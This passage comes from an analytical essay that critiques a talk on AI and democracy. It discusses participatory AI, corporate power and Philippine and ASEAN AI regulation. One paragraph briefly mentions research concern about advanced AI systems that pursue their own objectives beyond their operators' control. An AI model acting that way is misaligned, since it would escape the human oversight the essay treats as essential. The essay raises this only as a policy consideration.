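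**Empowerment** is how much influence participants have over the project and its results. In a machine translation project for African languages, more than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves online. They had no fixed roles and voted on meeting agendas. They gathered the data, built the models, judged the output and produced 46 benchmarks for translating between African and other languages.

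**Reciprocity** means participants get a fair return for what they contribute. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in 10 days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They refused to share the data with companies, insisting that any technology built from it should directly benefit Māori people.

**Reflexivity** means that the people involved in a project can examine it critically. Birhane and colleagues are lukewarm about the example, a set of workshop activities for documenting datasets, because the participants have set tasks and little room to ask whether anyone should build the system at all.

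They also list a fourth attribute, the duration of the task, which Lallana drops. They trace participation back to several traditions, including a British "socio-technical" approach in which workers helped design the systems they would use. This approach is close to the view of technology Lallana had brought to his work at UP.

The paper's warnings matter more for his argument, but the slides include none of them. Companies can take what volunteers produce and profit from it, which is a risk even for the African translation project. Invitations to participate tend not to reach the worst-off, including people with low literacy or no free time. Participation organised by a company or a parallel institution "cannot stand in for democratic politics", because workshop participants may lack the rights that citizens have in a democracy and the power to hold decision-makers to account.

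The last warning is awkward for a talk about deepening democracy, because participatory AI could improve a particular system, such as one that allocates benefits, but wouldn't by itself give citizens more power over the government that runs it. Citizens would gain that power only if officials had some obligation to act on what participants told them. Lallana doesn't say what the obligation would be, who would choose the participants or whether participants could stop a project.

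### If not Big Tech, then who?

Lallana's final slide reads, "AI can be democracy's ally, but not if it works for Big Tech". No earlier source for the line has turned up, so the wording may be his own, but the idea is older. In *How Artificial Intelligence Can Aid Democracy*, Sanders (2023) argued for an AI system that the government would develop and make available to every citizen, outside the control of any large technology company.

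The fear of corporate power is reasonable. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), published a month after Lallana's talk, warns that AI may concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy is left. But taking AI away from Big Tech doesn't settle who should have it. If it goes to the government, as Sanders proposes, Lallana's opening argument applies, because a would-be autocrat would want to inherit a state with its own powerful AI. Lallana needs to explain who would check the state, which he doesn't do in his slides.

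Lallana criticises the platforms' business model but proposes no rules for companies. He doesn't say whether he would tax the model, regulate it, break the companies up or only compete with them. The choice is harder for a country that gets much of its AI from abroad. In slides on the same theme, the Manila law firm Gorriceta Africa Cauton & Saavedra (2025) points out that countries like the Philippines have little bargaining power in international AI supply chains.

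Lallana also assumes in his closing line that AI will work for somebody. Some researchers doubt that this will be true of more advanced systems. The Journal of Democracy, which published Kreps and Kriner, has also run essays by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on catastrophic risk and by Tom Davidson on AI systems that pursue their own objectives. Lallana doesn't mention this risk, but it affects his conclusion, because public ownership and a civic purpose wouldn't make a system safe if its operators couldn't control it.

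### Philippine and ASEAN policy in 2026

Governments in the region have concentrated on rules for those who build and use AI, which Lallana left out. ASEAN published a guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024 and added guidance on generative AI in 2025. Inquirer's *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* explains that both are voluntary, so each member state decides how far to follow them. According to the same article, ASEAN's approach is stronger on principles such as safety and accountability than on the staff and institutions needed to enforce them. Lallana's talk has a similar weakness, because he sets out good aims but says little about how to carry them out.

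In the Philippines, members of the current Congress have filed at least 50 AI-related bills and resolutions. The main proposal for a general law is the AI Development and Regulation Act. Florano, Marfil and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Blueprint*, describe a draft that would:

- create a Philippine AI Commission, attached to the ICT department;
- sort AI systems into four levels of risk, from prohibited to minimal, with uses in elections and social welfare presumed high-risk;
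- give people the right to know that a machine made a decision about them, to get an explanation, to contest it and to have a human review it;
- punish violations with fines of 100,000 to 10 million pesos and prison terms of six months to 12 years.

These rights would give citizens a definite claim against a government or a company, which Lallana's remedies don't. But the draft, as described, wouldn't create civic platforms. The latest recorded step is a House working group meeting on 13 July 2026, reported in UP CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives* (2026).

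The House has moved faster on deception, passing a bill against troll farms and fake accounts in June 2026, according to Newsbytes.PH's *House passes bill targeting troll farms, fake accounts* (2026). The bill also covers AI-made images, video and audio released without disclosure in order to mislead the public. It responds more directly than anything Lallana proposes to the threats Kreps and Kriner describe. But a law against false content also gives officials power over what people say, and media advocates have objected to anti-disinformation legislation on free-speech grounds, according to Eco-Business' *Philippine anti-online disinformation bill feared to threaten freedom of speech*.

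The planning department has been preparing a separate AI governance framework as formal government policy. *Philippine AI governance framework set for rollout* (Inquirer, 2026) reports that an official at the country's 2026 National Innovation Day expected the framework to be final within two months and promised a "human-centered and rights-based approach". It is unclear whether the department has since adopted it. In September, the department urged agencies to keep human oversight and accountability when they use AI to monitor public programmes, according to *DEPDev chief warns against blind reliance on AI in gov’t* (Lopez, 2026).

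The planning secretary, Arsenio Balisacan, shares Lallana's interest in skills, but he talks about retraining workers so that AI drives economic growth, while Lallana wants citizens who can question the technology.

There is no evidence that Lallana shaped any of these measures. The draft law is linked to UP CIDS, where he was a professorial fellow in 2025, but neither the centre's policy brief nor its news item names him.

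UP CIDS's work on the draft is also a small test of participation in AI policy. In May 2026 it held a forum with 120 people online and 18 in the room, polled them on 14 questions and took the results to the House working group. This let participants reach lawmakers, which many consultations don't do. But only 11 to 49 people answered each question. They came from government, industry, universities and civil society groups, so the forum probably missed many of the people Birhane and colleagues worry about.

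The organisers also misreported one result. Florano and colleagues advise lawmakers to reconsider attaching the commission to the ICT department because, they say, more participants preferred the science department. In their own poll, the ICT department led by 39% to 35%. That is a difference of only one vote out of 23, but the error shows how much power the person writing the summary has.
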